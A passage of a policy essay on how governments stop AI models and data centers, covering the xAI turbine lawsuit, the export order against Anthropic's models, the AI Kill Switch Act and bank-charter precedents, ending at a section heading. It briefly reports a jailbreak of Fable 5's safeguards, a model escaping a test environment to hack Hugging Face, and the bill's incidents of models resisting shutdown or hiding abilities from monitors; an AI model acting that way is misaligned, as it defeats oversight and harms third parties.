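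Stanley warned that many military tools would suffer if a shortage of energy or spare computing power kept xAI from deploying, refining and upgrading the model. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, supplied a letter predicting "immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy" if the NAACP succeeded.

The department's lawyers also argued that the judge had no authority to review these reasons. The Clean Air Act lets the United States intervene in any citizen suit. The lawyers said that when the government intervenes as a plaintiff, it gains a plaintiff's right to drop the case before the defendant has answered. They added that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, so a private group should not be able to seek fines payable to the Treasury when the government does not want them.

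There is a reasonable argument behind this that elected governments should decide. They have to weigh smog in Southaven against the needs of the armed forces, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. The NAACP answers to its members, and a district judge hears only from the parties to the case. The federal government and the state had both concluded that the turbines should keep running. If a group can override both, it can make defense policy without being responsible for the consequences.

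The plaintiffs answered that Congress settled the question when it let citizens sue if officials will not. The NAACP, in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026), accused the department of arguing that xAI could break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". Laura Thoms of Earthjustice said the motion's real purpose was to protect wealthy technology companies, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. If military usefulness excused a company from getting a permit, any big AI developer could exempt its data centers by selling to the Pentagon, while small factories would still have to follow the rules.

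The plaintiffs had the stronger legal argument in the district court, and Coleman had explained in July why they might. Under the Clean Air Act, the government can already block a citizen suit by diligently prosecuting the violator itself, but neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done that. The department replied that requiring it to prosecute would take away the president's discretion to leave a violation alone. It also relied on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about private fraud suits. Coleman points out that the fraud statute, unlike the Clean Air Act, expressly allows the government to dismiss such suits and lets people sue without having been injured themselves.

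The facts behind the security claim are harder to judge, because the department's memorandum does not state how much of the military's use of Grok runs at Colossus 2 or how quickly that work could move elsewhere. In a power shortage, SpaceX might be able to keep Grok running for the military by cutting the capacity it rents to Anthropic, if its contracts allow this. The shortage would then probably not interrupt the military's use of Grok, but it would harm Anthropic and its customers.

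The administration's motives are also open to question. Elon Musk was the largest donor to President Trump's campaign, as Daly and Condon (2026) noted in *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*. The response might have been different under another administration or for another company. The administration did not object to every interruption of AI services, since it was willing to use an export-control order against Anthropic's models that year. Still, any government whose forces used a model could make the security argument, and would probably be sincere in many cases.

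### What the judge has decided

The EPA's administrator joined the motion in July, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*. This strengthened the motion somewhat, because the NAACP had argued that the Act gives the right to intervene to the administrator and not to the Justice Department.

Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the administrator could intervene in the suit but could not end it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "for whatever reason, decline to enforce the Clean Air Act", according to Lin's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). She found no plausible reading of the Act that would give the government a veto, and she did not share the government's constitutional doubts, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day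 in court* (2026).

On October 30 she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. According to Stan, she accepted that the state agency had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that the agency's opinion did not bind the court. Mississippi's plan follows the federal definition of a mobile source, and she found that the turbines did not meet it. She also held that citizen suits do not take over the president's powers, because the plaintiffs sue in their own names over harm to themselves.

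This ruling removed xAI's main defense, but Brown has not found that xAI broke the law. The NAACP still has to prove its factual claims.

The government may do better on appeal. It first appealed on September 18, before Brown had issued a written ruling, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. She called the appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that on October 23 the department filed a complaint asking her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection. Brown had rejected nearly the same argument four days earlier, so the complaint probably serves mainly to preserve the argument for the higher court.

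Several Fifth Circuit judges may be sympathetic to the government's argument. In a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, eight of the court's judges said that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven others saw no constitutional problem, but one of their reasons was that the government supported that suit. The Justice Department noted in its June motion that the xAI suit lacks that support. A win for the government could also limit citizen suits under other statutes, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*.

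The NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction has moved slowly. Brown originally set a hearing for August 24, but it had not taken place by October 12, when xAI's lawyers told the Fifth Circuit it was "looming". In late November, more than six months after the NAACP made the request, Earthjustice's page on the case listed no ruling on the injunction.

### Whether a judge would cut the power

A federal judge applies roughly the same test for a preliminary injunction as for a stay. The October 30 ruling makes the NAACP look more likely to win. The judge also considers irreparable harm. Earthjustice estimates that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, three times its estimate for the original 27 turbines. xAI's lawyers reply that the area officially meets federal air standards and that monitoring shows no violations.

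The rest of the test, which covers the effects on other people and the public interest, favors xAI. In the October 12 brief, which Bot Mutiny describes, its lawyers told the Fifth Circuit that after a shutdown Grok "would effectively cease to function", xAI would lose billions of dollars, and the effects would reach hundreds of millions of people, including users of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. xAI has an interest in making the harm sound large, and no court has yet tested these claims at a hearing.

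They are not absurd, though. The original 27 turbines could generate at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. If the later ones were about the same size, all 69 could generate around 1,270 MW, slightly more than the 1,246 MW of computing equipment that Epoch AI counted at Colossus 2 in late November. Cooling also needs power, and xAI had removed nearly a dozen turbines by October, so the grid or the permanent turbines may now supply part of the load. A sudden order against every temporary turbine could still stop much of the site.

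Courts also tend to defer to the military. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on Navy sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales, because it thought the need for a trained fleet outweighed the likely harm to the animals. The xAI case differs because a private company owns the equipment and also uses it for commercial work. Even so, a judge who had read Stanley's declaration would probably hesitate to order everything shut down immediately.

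Brown could take a gentler course by ordering pollution controls or requiring xAI to switch off the turbines in stages as permitted ones replace them. The state has already arranged a similar phase-out, with a retirement date for each temporary turbine. Campbell reported in July that the company expected removal to take a year (*SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026). Lin reports that the state gave some turbines five extra months because the permanent ones were late. A state board upheld the permit for the permanent turbines after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

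An injunction therefore becomes easier to grant but less useful as permitted turbines come into service. A judge can then ban the temporary turbines with less harm to customers or the military, but xAI will already have had the power it needed during its busiest period of construction. By mid-2027 there may be no temporary turbines left to shut down, although the court could still impose penalties for their past use.

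Those penalties would be modest for a company of this size. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million. One customer, Anthropic, owes about that much rent each day ($41 million) under the contract that SpaceX disclosed in May. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1.2 billion a year, or about a month's rent. Detection was nearly certain, because turbines on trailers are impossible to hide, but that did little to deter xAI. Its decision whether to keep running them depended almost entirely on the penalty it expected and on whether it thought it was breaking the law at all.

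State regulators have been willing to seek small penalties from the same company. In November they alleged that a subsidiary had begun building a data center in Southaven without the necessary water permits (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, 2026). It could face $6.1 million in fines (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026). At the May contract price, Anthropic's rent would cover that amount in under four hours. Musk had announced two more data centers for Southaven about a week before the allegations became public (Harress, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, 2026).

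### Enforcement that does not depend on the regulator

Without the citizen suit, there would probably have been no air-pollution case, because the state had declared the turbines exempt and the federal government wanted them to run. A statute that licensed data centers could include a similar right to sue. This would partly avoid the commitment problem, because a group like the NAACP would not take the blame for the disruption as a regulator would. An operator that expected private lawsuits would have to consider what a court might do, even if the regulator was friendly.

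A citizen suit puts the violation before a judge, but the judge must still be willing to act and weighs much of the same collateral harm that worried the regulator. A judge has some advantages over a regulator, such as life tenure and a duty to explain the decision in writing. Brown's October rulings also show that a judge can insist that a case go forward even when the president's lawyers say national security is at stake.

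Private suits would also be harder to use against a forbidden training run than against a gas plant. People can see and hear turbines, and thermal cameras on drones can show which ones are running. Outsiders usually can't tell what a building full of chips is computing, so they would depend on inspectors' reports or whistleblowers. Plaintiffs in federal court also need an injury of their own. The NAACP has members who breathe the air near the plant, but a plaintiff who feared a dangerous AI model would share that fear with everyone else. Courts usually treat such risks as too general or too speculative. A rival developer that had obeyed the limit and lost business to the violator might have a better claim.

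When writing the statute, Congress could require inspectors to publish their findings, so that outsiders would have evidence to use. It could also state whether the government may dismiss a private suit and on what grounds, which might have spared the NAACP four months of argument. Even a clear statute would not settle the government's constitutional objection to private suits for public fines. Letting private parties seek only an order to stop the violation would avoid much of that objection, but a judge who thought stopping the site would do too much harm could not impose a fine instead.

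## Stops that governments did order in 2026: two AI models and unfinished data centers

The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest AI models offline on June 12, 2026, three days before the Justice Department asked a court to protect xAI's turbines. Governments in Belgium, Thailand and Australia also held up large data center projects that year. None of these actions closed a working data center. Anthropic's customers could still use older models, and the unfinished sites had no customers yet.

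### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal order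 from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, effective immediately. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The order required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Americans could legally have kept using them, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realizing that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

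Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter, says he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details about this concern.

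The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, invoking a power over emerging technologies for the first time, according to an expert cited by Dawn. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because people use these models over a network and export rules do not generally control remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so this doubt did not delay the stop.

Export law also let the department skip most of the steps that would slow down a license revocation. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's usual rules on warnings, hearings and judicial review. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, according to S&P Global (2026). The government stopped the models about a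 day after it heard about the problem.

Restoring them took longer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency rejected its first changes as inadequate. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

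In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and computing power for their tests. It had already trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

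Anthropic's losses from the stop are not publicly known. In its stock market prospectus, the company warned that similar government actions could happen again and damage its reputation, but the Reuters account in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for sales lost in June. An outside forecast suggests that the lasting damage was small. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the central estimate of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 was $93 billion both before and after the order. The low-end estimate of the company's value after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. These figures are one forecaster's judgments, not measured losses. Anthropic went public in November,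 slightly earlier than forecast.

### Security or retaliation

A senior administration official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the jailbreak, and officials said the company could have avoided the order by taking their concerns more seriously, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had included no details, only the demand to withdraw the model, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Some outsiders had little sympathy for Anthropic because it had itself described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely.

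Others suspected that the government was punishing a critic. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. It wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Two days after the June order, Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, according to Fortune (2026).

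The technical evidence against the order is fairly strong. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified, according to Amazon's report. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, Fortune (2026) reported. An administration official replied that other models had not reached Mythos's level. Both sides could be right, since Amazon's researchers may have gotten nothing unusual out of Fable 5 while officials worried about what else bypassing the safeguards might unlock. Anthropic said that testers had found no method to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but officials had little time to confirm this before acting.

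Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI policy, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Later evidence suggests that the government had a real security concern, which its bad relationship with Anthropic probably made worse. The government ended the controls once its agencies were satisfied with the fixes, and later in June it asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy group that criticized the order as an abuse of power in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, conceded that another administration might have done the same.

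The suspicion matters for licensing even if it is wrong. Within four days, the same administration shut off Anthropic's models and went to court to keep xAI's turbines running. If operators conclude that penalties depend on political favor, a company with allies in the White House will estimate its chance of being closed at near zero.

### Why the models were easy to stop

Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for many businesses to build anything important on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that service could still be interrupted for customers whose software had switched automatically to the newest model. Those customers could usually send their requests to an older one. Programmers using Claude Code, one of Anthropic's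 fastest-growing products, mostly relied on older models, according to FutureSearch.

No data center closed either. Anthropic could presumably use the chips that had been running Fable 5 for something else, so an expensive site did not have to sit idle. If the government had instead shut the buildings where Anthropic runs its models, customers would also have lost Opus 4.8 and had to look for scarce capacity at other companies.

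The stop was also less risky for the officials who ordered it because it was reversible. If they had misjudged the jailbreak, they could lift the stop with another letter, and Anthropic could switch the models back on within a day. A data center closure would be harder to reverse after a few months, because customers would have moved, staff would have found other jobs and the owner might have sold the chips.

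The order still upset allied governments whose cyber defenders had been using the models, and members of both parties questioned Kessler about his agency's approach. Within a week, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to Lutnick asking about this new use of export law. But the order did little collateral harm and the government paid no compensation, so even a moderate security concern could justify a stop.

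The government also gained a reputation for acting. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release it more widely. The June executive order on AI had called the government's review of new models voluntary and had ruled out a licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress that after the Anthropic order, companies knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the review process. Because there were so few leading developers, one stop was enough to get the others' attention. It probably made the threat to suspend a new model believable, but a company would learn much less from it about the chance of losing a data center.

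### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a clearer power to stop AI models. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable and Mythos. It also cites an incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

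The bill would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the companies sell access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write rules requiring those companies to be able to cut off particular users, stop running a model or shut it down completely.

When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures, from mild to severe:

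- throttling, which means slowing a model down or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending the model
- shutting it down.

The Secretary would also have to consider moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, and the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure. These requirements resemble the pyramid of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, with some preparation for collateral harm. But the duty to consider critical infrastructure applies when the Secretary writes the rules, while the section on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident.

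The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow an emergency order after a "covered incident", which includes a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The term also covers unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not specify whether the court could pause an order while it considered the case, so the court would probably keep its ordinary power to do so.

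The Secretary could fine violators up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company could therefore face an immediate order to stop, but any fine for ignoring it would come later.

As drafted, Lieu and Moran's bill might not have authorized the stop of Fable, which they use as an example and which helped inspire the bill. The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Amazon's researchers seem to have found the Fable jailbreak by testing the model. The Secretary would also have to find that an incident had already occurred, while the Commerce Department acted against Fable because of what foreign users might do.

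The bill would do even less about a forbidden training run. It covers models that companies offer to others, so a model still in training would seem to fall outside it. Nothing in the text would let the government close a building, so a company could fully obey an order to shut down a model and still use the same chips to train a successor.

Congress had not passed the bill by late November. Lieu, the newly chosen chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September Senator John Kennedy was planning a separate kill switch bill, but senators had no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

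### Data centers stopped before they opened

Governments have been more willing to stop data centers that are unfinished. Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, even revoked a permit. In 2024 it had allowed Google to build three air-cooled data centers near Charleroi. Google later merged two of the buildings into a larger one and decided to cool the servers with water from the Sambre river. The regional administration approved the new plan in April 2026, but residents appealed, and the responsible minister, François Desquesnes, revoked the permit in August. He said Google wanted 600 cubic meters of water an hour and would return less than a quarter of it to the river, as Stan (2026) reported in *Belgium's Wallonia halts Google data centre after permit was revoked*.

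Google appealed but reportedly kept building. Residents noticed and told the environmental group Greenpeace, which investigated with satellite images and asked the regional government to step in. On November 26, about three months after the revocation, the region ordered Google to stop work. About 300 construction workers were on the site that day. A court hearing is due on January 7.

Desquesnes revoked a permit held by Google, one of the world's richest companies, which is some evidence that governments are sometimes willing to do this. But work continued after the revocation, and the region appears to have responded to that only after outsiders complained. Google may have expected to win its appeal, in which case stopping would have delayed the project by months for no benefit. An AI developer that lost its license could reason the same way and keep its machines running while it went to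 court.

Satellite images would not show that kind of defiance, so a regulator that revoked a license would need either inspectors on site from the first day or a way to cut the power.

Thailand stopped far more projects without accusing each developer of a violation. In early September, a new government commission suspended construction of 49 data centers but not the operation of the 35 already running, according to Stan's *Thailand halted more data centres than it has running* (2026). Another 117 were awaiting investment approval. Public anger had grown after a complaint about a data center being built next to a hospital in Bangkok. The city's governor said the case showed that developers could apply for permits as if they were building warehouses. Officials expected to issue new rules within a month and to apply them to existing facilities too.

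Thailand ordered the pause even though its Board of Investment had approved 88 AI and data center projects, worth about $27 billion, in the first half of the year. The government evidently wanted the investment, but could pause it without cutting off anyone's service. A pause that treats every developer alike is also easier to defend than singling out one company, though it punishes developers that did nothing wrong.

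The Australian state of Queensland deferred a decision on an A$32 billion data center project. Some headlines wrongly called this a license suspension. Queensland had not yet approved the project, so there was no license to suspend, and delaying a decision is much milder than revoking an approval.

Stopping a site early is easier partly because no users depend on it yet and less money is at stake. Computing hardware is the largest part of the cost, and much of it arrives late in construction. If a government stops a one-gigawatt project before the chips arrive, the developer has at most about $13 to $17 billion tied up in the site, roughly a third of the full price, and it can send the chips elsewhere. Early stops still hurt workers, lenders and tenants who have signed leases. The pressure to let a project continue grows as the opening date gets closer.

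A regulator could use this by licensing a large campus one building at a time and checking each building before it opens. These checks would not directly help against illegal training, which happens only after the chips are running. But a company caught training a forbidden model at one site will often have another under construction. Halting the new site would punish the company without interrupting service to its existing customers, much as a growth cap would.

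### Removing a tenant

The United States has also put pressure on a company that operates in data centers the US does not regulate. In November 2026 it placed Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars companies from buying advanced American technology without a license. Megaspeed faced allegations of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls.

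Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit, was renting 18 MW of capacity in Malaysia from DayOne, a data center owner based in Singapore. Immediately after the blacklisting, DayOne told its lenders that it would end the contracts within 90 days, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). DayOne wanted to sell shares in the United States, and investors would not reconsider the company while it had links to Megaspeed. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February, when American officials had only begun to investigate.

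When a tenant is blacklisted, the landlord can keep its building open and look for another tenant. The penalty falls mostly on the company accused of the violation, which makes blacklisting a more believable threat than closing the whole site. Blacklisting works less well when one tenant uses nearly all the machines. Speedmatrix's 18 MW is less than 2 percent of a one-gigawatt data center, but removing OpenAI from Abilene would leave hundreds of megawatts without a user. OpenAI's customers would also lose whatever ran there unless OpenAI found space elsewhere.

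## Large US banks: no charter revoked, growth capped instead

The AI models and building projects that governments stopped in 2026 had few or no established users. A large bank has millions of customers and does business with most other banks, so closing it could do enormous harm to others. US law still lets regulators revoke a bank's license after a conviction for money laundering. Since 2012, authorities have punished four very large banks for serious violations. All four kept their licenses, though regulators imposed other heavy penalties, one of which lasted more than seven years.

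### How a bank can lose its charter

A charter is a bank's license to operate. In the United States, a bank can get one from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury that supervises most of the largest banks. The Comptroller runs the OCC.

In 1992 Congress gave the Comptroller a way to end a bank's charter after a criminal conviction. The rules are in section 93(d) of Title 12, which is part of the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, and they depend on the crime:

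- If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Attorney General must notify the Comptroller. The Comptroller must then announce an intention to terminate the charter and schedule a hearing.
- If the conviction is for willfully breaking the rules on monitoring and reporting transactions, or for arranging transactions to evade those rules, the Comptroller may take the same steps but does not have to.

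A bank can keep its charter even after a mandatory hearing. The Comptroller must consider whether senior managers knew of the crime, whether the bank had policies against it, how fully the bank cooperated, and whether it has since improved its controls. Congress also requires the Comptroller to consider how far revoking the charter would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit. The law protects anyone who buys a convicted bank in good faith, so the owners could sell the bank and its customers would still have one.

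Prosecutors make the first decision in this process, but they do not supervise banks and cannot control what the Comptroller does later. A prosecutor worried about charter revocation can avoid it by not seeking a conviction.

### HSBC, 2012

HSBC is a British bank whose American subsidiary, HSBC Bank USA, holds a national charter. From 2006 to 2010, the subsidiary had far too few people checking for money laundering. It put Mexico in its lowest risk category until 2009, despite strong evidence that the risk was higher, and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American bank.

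Until 2006, other parts of HSBC also disguised payments for customers in countries under American sanctions, with notes such as "do not mention Iran". The US subsidiary's compliance staff had complained about such payments since 2001, but they continued. These facts come from the Justice Department's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, and HSBC accepted responsibility for the conduct.

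In December 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and pay $665 million in civil penalties, about $1.92 billion in all. The Justice Department filed four felony charges but agreed, under a deferred prosecution agreement, not to pursue them if the bank kept its promises for five years. HSBC had already replaced almost all of its senior management. The bank was not convicted, so section 93(d) never applied.

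*Too Big to Jail* (2016), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, uses Treasury emails to trace how prosecutors reached this decision. On September 4, 2012, the head of the Justice Department's money laundering section told other agencies that she was considering whether to seek a guilty plea. Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed). He warned that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could cause serious financial instability in Europe and Asia.

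On September 11, OCC staff said that if HSBC pleaded guilty, the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking its charter, and that they could not rule one out. British regulators replied that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster".

In November Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting at which the Justice Department offered HSBC's executives a deferral of prosecution. Officials called the offer take-it-or-leave-it and gave the bank a week to accept, but it went on negotiating for almost another month and won softer terms. Under the first draft, an executive whose unit failed its compliance score would have lost the whole year's bonus, but the final version applied only to senior executives and said they could lose it, not that they would.

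The plea prosecutors had in mind was for poor monitoring, not money laundering, so the hearing would have been optional. HSBC would have lost its charter only if the Comptroller chose to hold a hearing and then, after considering the bank's customers, chose termination. That seems very unlikely for a bank that British regulators considered the second most important in the world to financial stability. Yet even this small chance helped deter prosecutors from seeking a conviction, much as the death penalty deterred Ayres and Braithwaite's juries from convicting when they thought it excessive.

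Officials also had little idea how much harm a conviction would do. David Cohen, a Treasury undersecretary, told senators in 2013 that the Justice Department had asked the Treasury for guidance and that the Treasury could not meaningfully assess the harm. The most alarming predictions came from Britain, whose government had an interest in protecting the bank.

The staff report is partisan, and the full committee did not adopt it, though no members dissented, according to Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department*. Its evidence on motives is mostly secondhand, because the emails record what Treasury officials heard from prosecutors. The Justice Department did not hand over its own records. Holder told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, but in May he told the House that banks "are not too big to jail". Fear of the consequences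 was very probably a major reason for the decision, but the emails cannot show whether it was the only one.

### The example of Arthur Andersen

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, did much to make American prosecutors cautious about convicting large companies. In March 2002 the Justice Department indicted the firm for obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, a bankrupt energy company it had audited. Clients left within weeks. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. Nearly all of its roughly 85,000 employees had nothing to do with Enron.

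In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the ruling came too late to save the firm. A regulator that revokes a license runs a similar risk, since a court might find years later that the regulator was wrong, after the customers and staff have left.

Some scholars think prosecutors generalized too much from this one case. In a 2013 article, the lawyer Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. This is useful evidence, but prosecutors choose which companies to convict, and they may have offered deferred prosecution to the ones most likely to collapse. The companies they convicted would then have been the sturdier ones.

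Andersen was also unusually fragile. An auditor depends on its reputation, its clients could move to four large rivals, and the Enron scandal was driving them away before the indictment. A data center operator is less likely to collapse this way. While chips are scarce, its customers would have nowhere else to go, and most of them probably care more about whether the machines work than about the owner's criminal record. The site would probably keep running after a conviction unless the licensing law made revocation automatic.

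### BNP Paribas, 2014

In June 2014, less than two years after the HSBC settlement, the Justice Department did obtain a guilty plea from BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank. The bank admitted conspiring to move billions of dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, in violation of US sanctions, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. The French government had protested, and President François Hollande had raised the case with President Obama.

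New York's Department of Financial Services could have moved to revoke the state license of BNP's New York branch. Instead, it suspended the branch's dollar clearing for all of 2015 for the business lines most involved in the violations, chiefly the financing of oil and gas trades from certain offices. Dollar clearing means settling dollar payments between banks, which usually happens through accounts in New York even when neither bank is American.

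The suspension took effect six months after the settlement, which gave BNP time to arrange for another bank to clear those payments. BNP told investors that it expected no material effect on the clients concerned. The bank lost some business and had the embarrassment of letting a competitor handle its customers' payments. But the oil traders could still pay for their oil, because other banks had the capacity to clear BNP's dollar payments. Suspending only the training at a data center would do similarly little harm to outsiders.

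The financial disaster that British officials had predicted for HSBC did not follow BNP's plea. Credit Suisse had pleaded guilty that May to helping Americans evade taxes, and it stayed open too. These cases make the fears of 2012 look exaggerated, but they don't show what would have happened if regulators had threatened either bank's licenses. The authorities made a conviction safe by ruling out the loss of licenses, the penalty feared in HSBC's case. Prosecutors had consulted the regulators beforehand, and BNP could announce along with its plea that it would keep its licenses.

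### The Wells Fargo growth cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees had created millions of fake accounts in customers' names. Managers had set sales quotas that were hard to meet honestly. Further scandals followed, and on February 2, 2018, the Fed forbade the bank to grow. It was Janet Yellen's last business day as the Fed's chair (Wieczner 2018, *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*).

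The cap applied to total assets, which for a bank are mostly the loans it has made and the securities it owns. Wells Fargo's total assets could not exceed their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. Because assets rise and fall as customers deposit and withdraw money, the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied the limit to the average for each quarter and the one before it. The Fed described the restriction as "unique and more stringent" than its penalties for similar conduct at other bank holding companies, according to Business Standard's *Yellen's blow to Wells Fargo*.

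To get the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk control, get the Fed's approval for them, and carry them out. An outside expert acceptable to the Fed then had to review the results. The order set a deadline of September 30, 2018, for that first review, so the Fed may have expected the cap to last a year or less. The Fed lifted the cap on May 30, 2025. The rest of the order, which required a second outside review, ended in March 2026.

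Wells Fargo agreed to all this in advance. Every director signed the order, and the bank gave up its rights to a hearing and to challenge the order in court, so the Fed skipped most of the procedure that a contested license revocation would involve. Banks tend to give in to their supervisors because they need the supervisors' approval for many other things. An AI developer that dealt with its regulator only over chip licenses might be more willing to fight.

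### What the cap cost

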